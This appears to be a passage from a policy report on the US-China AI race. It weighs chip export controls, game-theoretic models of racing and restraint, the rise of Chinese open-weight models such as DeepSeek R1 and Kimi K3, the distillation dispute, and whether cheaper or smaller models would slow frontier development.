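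China's best models were six to nine months behind American ones in late 2026, according to estimates that senators cited to the Commerce Department. Chan told Congress that export controls and a lack of capital have left Chinese laboratories short of compute, which holds them back. American companies spend many times more on data centres, so they would probably have had more compute even without the controls. Nobody knows how much of the lead is due to the controls and how much to the difference in capital.

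Black-market prices are better evidence that the controls work. Downing reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million by November. Chinese buyers would not pay inflated prices, or rent from data centres abroad, if they could easily get enough good chips at home.

Large-scale smuggling shows that enforcement has been poor, but it also suggests that better enforcement could achieve a lot. Losing almost half its compute would set China back about six months at the growth rate in Gan's model of a pause, which is substantial compared with a lead of six to nine months. In practice the loss would be smaller, because smugglers would find new routes and the chips already in China would stay there.

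Critics answer that the controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that they also dragged Japan and the Netherlands, which make important chipmaking equipment, into the contest. China was already pursuing independence and had set up a national chipmaking fund in 2014, but the controls strengthened that aim and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 suggests that it now values self-reliance enough to give up compute for it, so easing the controls may not restore China's dependence on American chips.

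The Washington Examiner's *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) makes the commercial version of this objection, arguing that the American lead depends on the rest of the world continuing to build on American technology. Huawei could win any customer in Malaysia or Brazil that Nvidia cannot supply.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that the case for chip controls depends largely on when superintelligence arrives, as Sullivan and a co-author have also written. The controls reduce China's compute now, while their main drawback, a stronger Chinese chip industry, takes years to appear. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 can reasonably accept that drawback, but anyone who expects it in 2045 should worry that the controls will have created an independent rival long before then.

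The hostility that the controls cause is harder to measure. Beijing called the November rule "economic coercion", but Xi still met Trump days later. If the controls make China fear American dominance more, they increase hostility as well as the American lead, and the two have opposite effects on safety.

### Who would spend the lead on safety?

The argument for a long lead assumes that the leader would slow down at the right moment. But several competing American companies share the lead over China, so the government would have to slow them all at once. Many people who want to beat China oppose the rules that would let the government do that.

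A country can also lose its lead before using it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which AI companies reach about level two or three, and only the highest level would keep out a determined major state. A rival that steals a model's weights catches up at once if it has enough compute to run and improve the model. Chip controls would still help after such a theft, but tighter security at American laboratories would protect the lead more directly and give China less reason to feel threatened.

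Even at six to nine months, the lead is shorter than the one to two years that Aschenbrenner thought would give a reasonable margin. It could still leave enough time for a short delay to fix a known fault, but probably not for a research programme of unknown length, which alignment may require.

### Testing the reply to the case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is against a country's own interest, even if most of what supporters of racing assume is true. The table adds the two stages between their prisoner's dilemma and their stag hunt to show how much each of their judgements contributes to the change. The scores are for one country, and its rival faces the same ones.

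| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that winning brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Much of the paper concerns catastrophic risks. Counting them makes a mutual race worse for both countries but does not change the decision, because each still does better by racing, whether its rival races (a payoff of 1 rather than 0) or holds back (4 rather than 3).

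Doubts about dominance lower the score for racing alone to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the strict sense. A country now does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. It would therefore race unless it were certain that its rival would hold back.

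The conclusion therefore depends on the last step, which raises the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. If cooperation adds a bonus b to the original 3, holding back is the better choice when the chance that the rival also holds back exceeds 1/(1 + b). That threshold is one in three for a bonus of 2, two in three for a bonus of 0.5, and four in five for a bonus of 0.25. The order of the scores is enough to make mutual restraint stable, but a government deciding whether to risk it also needs to know how large the bonus is.

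The bonus represents joint safety research, less risk of war and enforceable rules. Two countries that happened not to race would get few of these benefits, so the 5 applies to a working agreement. The numbers support seeking one, but they do not support an American pause without one, and the paper does not claim that they do.

The case against racing would be much stronger if human extinction were counted as far worse than domination by a rival, a possibility Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention but set aside. If a mutual race scored −1 instead of 1 in the third row, holding back would never be worse than racing, even without any benefit from cooperation. Supporters of racing would answer that a lone Chinese race could also cause extinction, so the score for holding back alone should fall as well. The dispute then depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If two hurried programmes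 are much more dangerous than one, the United States may do better to hold back even while China races. But if one programme already creates nearly all the danger, holding back alone gains little safety and gives up the benefits of winning.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic because each country's choice affects the other's. In 2025 they also saw little government investment in frontier AI and a free flow of researchers between countries. They also discuss deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, first through covert action and cyberattacks, and with missiles as a last resort. Deterrence could buy time, but they are undecided about it because a mistaken strike could start a war and better algorithms would eventually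 make large, visible data centres unnecessary.

Their preferred alternative, an agreement that each side can verify, does not require the United States to give up its lead first. Washington could keep the chip controls while it negotiated and offer to relax them in return for limits on both countries' frontier models. The same chips might help inspectors verify those limits. The offer would be credible only if Beijing believed American companies would slow down too.

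## Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek to Kimi

The United States designed its chip controls to keep China well behind in AI. Since January 2025, however, Chinese companies have released models that come close to the best American ones, at low prices and with weights that anyone can download. So far there is little evidence that such models will calm the AI race. Prices have fallen, but American companies still release new models every few months, and Washington has tightened its chip controls.

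### Three releases

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1 in January 2025, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about one thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Investors panicked, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in American stock market history. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond DeepSeek* that users liked DeepSeek's models because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough, even if users did not think the models were the best for every purpose.

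DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, which made frontier AI look cheaper than it was. That sum covers only the final stage, in which DeepSeek taught an existing model to reason, and that model had already cost several million dollars. Costs have since risen a great deal. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, cites an estimate of about $200 million for a frontier open-weight model in 2026.

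Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights 11 days later. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 standard tests. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose the tests, so these counts probably make K3 look better than it is.

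K3 did worst in professional knowledge work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts Fable 5 ahead there by 92 points on the Elo rating scale, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time. K3 cost $3 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $15 per million of output, about 30 per cent of Anthropic's price for Fable 5.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and its weights on 4 November. It kept K3's base model but used far more computing power in the later stages of training. The new model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer work, according to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2 per cent. Other tests show a much wider gap. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch, reports scores of 31.5 for the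 model and 65.0 for a closed rival on rebuilding whole programs.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot also removed training data about hacking before it released the weights. This lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent. The drop is modest, but it shows that a Chinese company can limit some of a model's abilities and still release its weights.

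### How far behind the models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. It counts back from the day an open model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before the Kimi weights came out.

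| Model | Weights public | Price against American rivals | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | About one thirtieth of o1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 30% of Claude Fable 5 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Half of Claude Opus 5.5, same as GPT-6.1 Sol | 64 |

Across these three releases, the Chinese models came closer to the frontier and their discount shrank. The narrowing of the gap is less certain than it looks in the table, because Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in 2024.

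The gap also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. Moonshot had, however, been selling access to it since October. Counting from that date instead of from the release of the weights, the gap at launch was 52 days.

Results vary a good deal with what researchers test. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general capability between January and May 2026. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that the best open model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported a slightly smaller gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones,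 whose questions developers cannot see.

| Source | What it measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 |

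The last two rows suggest that Chinese developers, who make most of the best open models, do better on tests they can prepare for, so the private figure is probably closer to what users would notice on unfamiliar work. It is also closer to the six to nine months that American senators cited to the Commerce Department.

Even these figures understate the gap between the best American and Chinese systems, because most cover only publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos, a restricted model that Anthropic had announced five months earlier. On 100 hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 6 per cent, while earlier models had never succeeded.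 Anthropic had had those five months to improve on Mythos.

Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but with much less compute, these are unlikely to be as far ahead of their public ones as American companies' are. A government that fears a decisive advantage cares about the best system in existence, released or not. A small gap between public models therefore does little to reassure Beijing, and Washington can't use it to judge how safe its lead is.

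### Who uses them

The best-known figures on usage come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models. Chinese open models handled 1.2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent a year later, according to a study that Kotasthane and colleagues cite. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that Chinese models from five companies held the top five places in the week of K3's release. In August DeepSeek received more requests than any other developer, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place.

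OpenRouter's data exaggerates the shift because the service attracts developers who shop around on price. People who use ChatGPT, or whose employers have a contract with Anthropic, do not show up in it. OpenRouter's rankings also count tokens or requests, so a cheap model that sorts millions of emails can outrank an expensive one that brings in far more revenue.

Download figures support this. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers with 15.8 per cent. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in September 2025, 63 per cent of new models adapted from existing ones were based on Chinese models. Many of these adapted models are experiments. In a survey Mozilla published with the research firm SlashData, 79 per cent of developers used open models and 71 per cent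 used closed ones, but open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often.

Start-ups have the most to gain from low prices. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, released in July 2026, cost about 3 cents per task in tests by Artificial Analysis. The programmer Simon Willison noted that every model with a better score cost between 40 cents and $3. That month, Indian companies were switching to Chinese models to control costs, and one investor said start-ups were cutting their costs by "an order of magnitude".

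The Chinese government is courting developing countries directly. In July 2026 Xi Jinping announced a 29-country organisation for cooperation on AI and promised 5,000 training places. Low prices and downloadable weights make that offer more attractive, though few users can run the largest models themselves. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can load, so most customers rent it from Moonshot or a cloud company.

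### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Kotasthane and colleagues reject the common explanation that Chinese companies let others run their models because they have too few chips to serve millions of users themselves. They give two reasons. Chinese cloud providers have had spare capacity for running models, which older chips can do well enough. And Alibaba, which has the most computing power in China, has also released the most models, while smaller companies with fewer chips have often tried to keep theirs closed.

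The example of Alibaba is the stronger objection. Chinese companies also pay a great deal for smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, so spare capacity on old hardware does not meet all their needs. But scarcity explains the design of the models better than the decision to give them away. Most use a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for any one piece of text. K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, which saves a lot of computing.

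Chinese labs also release model weights to gain reach and reputation. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that contributing to open source "earns us respect", and that OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. The Chinese government encourages open releases. Alibaba kept its Qwen 3.7 Max model closed in May 2026 but released the weights of its successor in July. Xi had just called for more openness in a speech, which the technology analyst Ben Thompson suspects influenced Alibaba's decision.

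Free models also hurt competitors that make their money by selling access to closed ones. A Chinese model only has to be good enough that customers won't pay much more for an American one. In March 2024, before Moonshot adopted this strategy, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that a company with a leading model would probably be irrational to release it, and that "the laggards" might do so instead. If he still thinks so, Moonshot could stop publishing its weights once it catches up.

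Finally, some companies earn money from other services. Developers who build on Alibaba's free Qwen models often rent Alibaba's computers to run them, and its cloud revenue grew by 34 per cent in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Moonshot and Zhipu have no comparable business. Caixin Global describes their business model as deeply flawed, because they burn cash while competitors sell what the two companies have made. Moonshot has begun to protect itself through K3's licence, which requires a company that sells access to AI models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in a year.

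Public money makes this easier to afford. Provincial governments give developers vouchers that cover 20 to 50 per cent of their cloud costs for training, and state-guided funds invest in start-ups. Kotasthane and colleagues conclude that the policy has so many separate motives that it would survive the loss of any one.

They still expect Beijing to restrict releases gradually from about late 2028, after three changes. First, the number of Chinese developers would have to fall from hundreds to between five and eight large companies that the state can coordinate, which is already happening. Second, foreign customers would have to depend on Chinese cloud services enough to stay as paying customers, which might take another 12 to 18 months. Third, other countries' open models would have to be good enough to keep American prices down without Chinese help, and the timing of this change is the hardest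 to predict.

China could restrict its open-weight models by delaying foreigners' access to the weights by six months, or by requiring licences for the most capable models. The main argument against expecting this is that China dominated the solar panel market and never limited exports, because its producers needed the sales.

This forecast is based mainly on commercial motives, but a security scare could bring the decision forward. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that regulators had already asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese models freely. A restriction would affect only future models, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

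### The distillation dispute

American companies say that Chinese developers caught up partly by distilling their models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025, when Microsoft's security team reportedly found accounts linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data. After K3 appeared, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable. He said Moonshot had an internal platform that let it switch quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. His post did not include evidence for the claim.

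Outside researchers have also found some evidence. K3 sometimes calls itself Claude when asked which model it is. A separate study found that an earlier Kimi model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 use tools in more similar ways than Anthropic's own models do. The first finding is weak evidence because the internet is full of text written by Claude, and any developer may have collected some by accident. Accident is less likely to explain the similar tool use.

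In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Kyle Chan (2026) accepts that distillation is a real problem but argues that the gap between Chinese and American models is too narrow for copying alone to explain K3. He points to the talent and money that China has put into AI. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, similarly attributes K3 to steady improvements in data, algorithms and training tools.

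The dates support Chan. Raschka counts 37 days between the release of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot's announcement of K3. That was long enough to collect Fable's answers for the final stages of training, but probably not to build a model of K3's size around them. Moonshot could have spent much longer copying older Claude models. Both sides may therefore be right. Distillation may have somewhat improved a model that Moonshot could largely have built without it.

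People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Thompson calls American companies hypocritical for forbidding it when they trained their own models on other people's writing without permission. He proposes a law that would make such training legal and stop AI companies from banning distillation, at least by American firms. This would help American open models compete, but it would weaken each laboratory's reason to pay for original research.

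The effect of an American slowdown on the race depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. If most of it does, a slowdown by American companies would slow their Chinese rivals too, as in Gan's model of a pause, and Washington would have less to fear from holding back. If Chinese companies could have built K3 largely by themselves, a pause by the United States alone would give them time to catch up and then pull ahead. American companies that stress distillation to win tougher rules are therefore, perhaps unintentionally, also making a case for slowing down themselves.

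### Did cheap models slow anyone down?

American investment kept growing after R1. In the three weeks after its release, Meta told investors that it would invest up to $65 billion in 2025, Alphabet about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion, all well above the year before. Meta announced its plan three days before Nvidia's shares crashed, so R1 did not cause this growth, but the crash did not stop it. Graylin's later figure of over $800 billion a year covers more companies, but it does not plausibly indicate a fall in spending.

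K3 may be a more serious threat to this spending. Axios points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at prices that depend on frontier AI staying scarce and profitable. If customers move to cheaper models, investors may become less willing to pay for the next data centre. It is too early to see such an effect, because companies order chips and electricity years ahead and K3 is less than five months old.

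American companies have not released models less often either. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 before the end of the year. Between the launches of K3 and K3.1 Pro, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Google released Gemini 4 Argon. There is no good evidence that K3 made them hurry. The American companies were already competing closely with each other, and a new model takes longer to develop than the few weeks between K3 and Fable 5.1.

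Prices have changed more, partly because of Chinese competition. K3 cost 30 per cent as much as Fable 5 but 60 per cent as much as the best-scoring closed model in September, so the price of the leading closed model had halved. Part of this fall, however, reflects which of Anthropic's model lines happened to be in front. Chinese developers also face price competition from American ones. When Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro a third below K3, it was only matching what OpenAI already charged for GPT-6.1 Sol.

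Much of the decline in prices has other causes. According to Mozilla, the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, costs about one sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months earlier. Prices fell by roughly two thirds a year, and the fall began well before R1. Chinese prices do not always fall. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its prices for output text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first such increase by an open-weight developer.

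The clearest commercial effect is that more American companies now publish weights. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by a former OpenAI executive, made its debut with an open-weight model the week K3 launched. Nvidia has expanded its own open models, and Amazon released one called Ergo on 1 December. Axios presents the Thinking Machines and Nvidia efforts as responses to China. Nvidia also has a simpler motive, since it sells the chips people need to run free models.

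Washington's reaction is the easiest to trace to particular Chinese models. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation and of using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. K3 also helped prompt the November rule on rented chips, which covers exports to Thailand, although the administration had other reasons to act, including the Megaspeed scandal.

Washington did not oppose open models in general. On 24 July, 273 companies and research institutions, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google, argued in a letter that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem. Many of the signatories sell the chips and cloud services that open models need. According to Mozilla, the government debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

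R1 and K3 made capable AI cheaper for everyone, but they also showed that China was closer to the frontier than Washington had believed. That second fact alone could explain the new controls, so these events are not a clean test of whether cheap models can calm a race. Amodei had said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, and K3 appeared ten weeks later. An equally cheap and capable model from Meta would hardly have alarmed American officials as much. Ergo could have provided that comparison, but it was about six months behind the closed frontier and three months behind Kimi.

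## When cheaper or smaller models would ease the rivalry

Cheap Chinese models had not visibly slowed the AI race by December 2026. Those who think cheap models would slow it can answer that these were not yet cheap enough, or close enough to the frontier, to test the idea. They are right that a country has little reason to hurry if it gains little by winning. But releasing cheap models also narrows the gap between rivals, and a leader finds it harder to slow down when a rival is close behind. Cheap models therefore lower the danger only if they shrink the winner's advantage by a larger proportion than they shrink the lead.

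### The case for cheap models

Shao and Graylin (2026) argue in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* that the real contest is between open and closed models. They want both countries to treat civilian AI as a "global public good" while each keeps its own national security programmes. They point out that DeepSeek's V4 Flash came within one point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60 per cent less per task, even after OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80 per cent. If every new model faced such competition, developers would earn little from being first.

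In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says a new model takes the top benchmark score every week or two. Its maker may have spent ten or even a hundred times as much as a competitor that catches up weeks or months later. Graylin also distinguishes a race to a benchmark, which has a finish line, from competition between platforms, which never ends and depends on how many people build on each one. If AI is mainly a competition between platforms, no country can win it permanently.

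The financial argument is that if a free competitor soon matches every leading model, investors have less reason to pay billions for the next training run. Some people who make this argument dislike its conclusion, including Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. After the release of Kimi K3, he wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". cloudmagazin (2026) explains that he meant they slow the development of better models, not the adoption of models. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes his warning that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism".

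Interconnects agrees with Ball about the effect of free models but argues that it is good for society. Free models reduce the profits that American laboratories can reinvest and lower their valuations, which makes it harder for them to raise money. Interconnects predicts that this will delay the most powerful AI without ruining OpenAI or Anthropic. Society would have more time to solve the hard problems, and power would be less concentrated.

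Free models can have this effect even if few customers switch to them. The analyst Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI* that they "don't need to win market share to set the price". A customer who could switch to a free model can bargain for a discount on a paid one.

A slowdown would help most if safety work didn't slow too. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a hazard above 1 rules out permanent racing. If a shortage of money cut the companies' top speed by a quarter and safety work continued at the same pace, a hazard above 0.5 would be enough to rule it out. But the frontier companies also pay for much of the safety research, so the same shortage could slow that research too.

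The start-up founder Turtel, in *Flooding the AI Frontier*, agrees that open weights weaken American companies' pricing power and make their research budgets harder to justify, but sees this as a threat. Turtel compares it with the way subsidised Chinese factories undercut American manufacturers, and argues that Chinese laboratories depend less on profit. If so, cheap models would slow only the American side, which would be unlikely to reassure Washington. But the two sides may differ less than Turtel suggests, since Moonshot and Zhipu also need paying customers. Turtel also doubts that the strategy could stop American progress, because several technology giants can fund AI from their other businesses.

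Lower profits don't always mean less research. Fernández Domingos and Han cite an inverted-U relation between competition and innovation, in which more competition first encourages innovation and then discourages it. Nobody knows which side of the peak the AI industry is on. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), people used both open and closed models more after R1, and demand for compute did not fall. The paper also finds that K3 had no clear economic advantage over other frontier models once its speed and token use are taken into account. R1 was cheap but about four months behind the frontier, and K3 was closer but not clearly cheaper to use, so neither release fully tested whether cheaper models would ease the rivalry.

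### If nobody could get ahead

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the argument for openness mathematically. In its main example, three laboratories divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on stronger models. Working faster on stronger models leaves less time to learn how to control them, and a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, one laboratory wins a prize worth half the industry's value. A year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

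Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. For a racing laboratory, this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start matters, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month. A common rule that binds every laboratory has a hurdle of only 0.25 per cent, because nobody loses ground by waiting.

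| Situation | Compute spent on stronger models | Months to top-level AI | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three race for half the reward | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Three compete, but speed earns no prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| All publish every finding at once | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In the last row, no laboratory can get ahead, so none is rewarded for moving faster. Each laboratory's research also advances the whole industry, so each has to consider all the danger its work adds. The laboratories therefore voluntarily slow down as much as they would under a common rule.

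Free models have a possible drawback because they help new companies enter the market, and the table shows that more competitors raise the risk. If commoditisation halves κ but the number of laboratories grows from three to five, the prize's share of the larger industry falls to 0.375 and the hurdle is about 6.9 per cent. That is still below 8.3 per cent, but it implies a risk of between 53 and 75 per cent instead of 49, even if the new laboratories add no danger of their own.

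These figures are for a scenario in which racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk. If that risk is 25 per cent, removing the prize closes 69 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with 91 per cent in the main example.

Real releases fall well short of Gan's ideal. They come late, which preserves a head start, and companies keep some research private. Gan's model also does not account for published findings reaching foreign rivals, so it cannot show how openness would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. A company that downloads an open-weight model such as K3 can run and adapt it, but cannot learn from the weights alone how to train a successor. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data.

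### A smaller lead and a smaller prize

The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how far the winner's advantage would have to fall. In a two-team race where capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the winner's advantage (called "enmity" in the model). The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for either country.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
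|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |

If the lead falls from 0.3 to 0.1, enmity must fall from 1 to below about 0.33 for the risk to drop under 70 per cent. Even halving enmity would leave the race more dangerous than it was before the lead shrank.

Only the proportions matter, so they can be compared with the market. In Raschka's figures, the gap between a new Chinese open model and the closed frontier fell over 22 months from 130 days for R1 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If that gap measured the lead, enmity would have had to fall by more than half in that time. Washington's tighter chip controls suggest that enmity didn't fall that much. The comparison is rough because the gap covers only public models. The gap also narrowed mostly because Chinese companies improved, which they could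 have done without publishing their weights.

The moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues offers more hope for agreements. When uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), its formulas give these thresholds for C, the cost of a catastrophe.

| Lead | Winner's advantage | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | The leader pauses even if the laggard races if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
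| 0.05 | 1 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

A smaller lead makes a mutual pause easier, because a laggard with a fair chance of winning has less to gain from breaking it. But it also makes the leader much less willing to pause alone, because it can no longer expect to win despite pausing. At C = 2, for example, a leader with a lead of 0.2 pauses while the laggard races, but with a lead of 0.05 both race. The winner's advantage would have to fall to about 0.32 to make the leader as willing to pause alone as before. Commoditisation therefore helps more when the two governments are negotiating than when the world relies on the leader to restrain itself.

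### Bostrom's warning about openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why the leader in a tight race has so little room to slow down. He uses "openness" mainly to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. If everyone has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate the developers, so more of them stay close to the leader.

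Bostrom supposes that a developer needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of a system is complete. A developer with the lead of six to nine months that senators estimated could just about finish this work before a rival caught up, but a lead of 64 days would be too short. A safe system might also be slower or less capable than an unsafe one, perhaps a hundred times slower, and only a developer with a comfortable lead could accept that handicap.

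Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one doing so would be 27 per cent with three developers and 65 per cent with ten.

Openness has the political benefit of making it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI. But it also makes computing power more important, since fewer other advantages remain. The United States has far more compute than China, so sharing algorithms could make chip controls matter more to both governments, and Beijing might resent them more.

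Bostrom doubts that many AI systems of similar strength would keep each other in check, as some people hope, partly because systems built from the same template may share the same flaw. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. A hidden fault in Qwen could survive in many of them.

Bostrom's paper also argues for sharing, because developers who expect to benefit from advanced AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. But a company that can stop publishing its models whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but withheld those of Muse Spark when it launched that model in 2026. In October it offered a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of Muse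 Spark Open. Other companies got a useful model, but no assurance that Meta would share its best one. Bostrom suggests firmer ties between developers, such as owning shares in each other's companies or running joint research ventures. He also favours openness about safety methods in almost all cases.

Bostrom's best guess about the speed of research conflicts with Ball's. He thinks a rule forcing every company to be open might reduce investment by removing monopoly profits, but one developer that chooses to publish its ideas probably speeds up progress, because others can build on them. He makes a partial exception for products that compete directly with commercial ones, and K3 is such a product. Ball's argument is therefore more plausible for finished models than for published research, and Chinese companies release both.

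### Small and specialised models

Frontier models would also become less valuable if people used smaller models for ordinary work. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues argue that AI agents mostly repeat a few specialised tasks, and that small models can do many of these well enough and more cheaply. An agent might only have to choose a tool and fill in a form, which doesn't require broad knowledge of history or medicine.

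*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, reports estimates that serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion, and that small models could handle 40 to 70 per cent of the calls that three open agent systems make to large ones. If every call to a large model had originally cost the same, the switch would reduce the total cost of the calls by 36 to 68 per cent. In a later experiment that *Exstill* describes, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to choose among more than 10,000 tools and beat a model 50 times its size on a test of tool use.

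Small models might ease the rivalry in two ways. Frontier companies would lose much of their routine business, and with it some of the income that pays for bigger models. Countries could also get most of the economic benefits of AI without owning the most powerful system. That would suit China's AI Plus initiative, and Washington would have less reason to fear that a Chinese lead would slow American economic growth.

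But the tasks left for large models are the ones that matter most to the race. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, such as multi-step reasoning or safety-critical judgements. Scientific discovery and AI research are full of such cases. Companies could also use the computing power they save on routine work to train their next frontier model. So although small models are a good way to spread the benefits of AI, they do little to reduce the fear that a rival will build superintelligence first.

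### Old models are cheap, new ones are not

In *The moat is moot*, the blogger Nicolas (2026) accepts that any given level of AI becomes about ten times cheaper each year. But customers also pay for the newest models, so a company can profit by staying ahead even if each of its models soon becomes a commodity.

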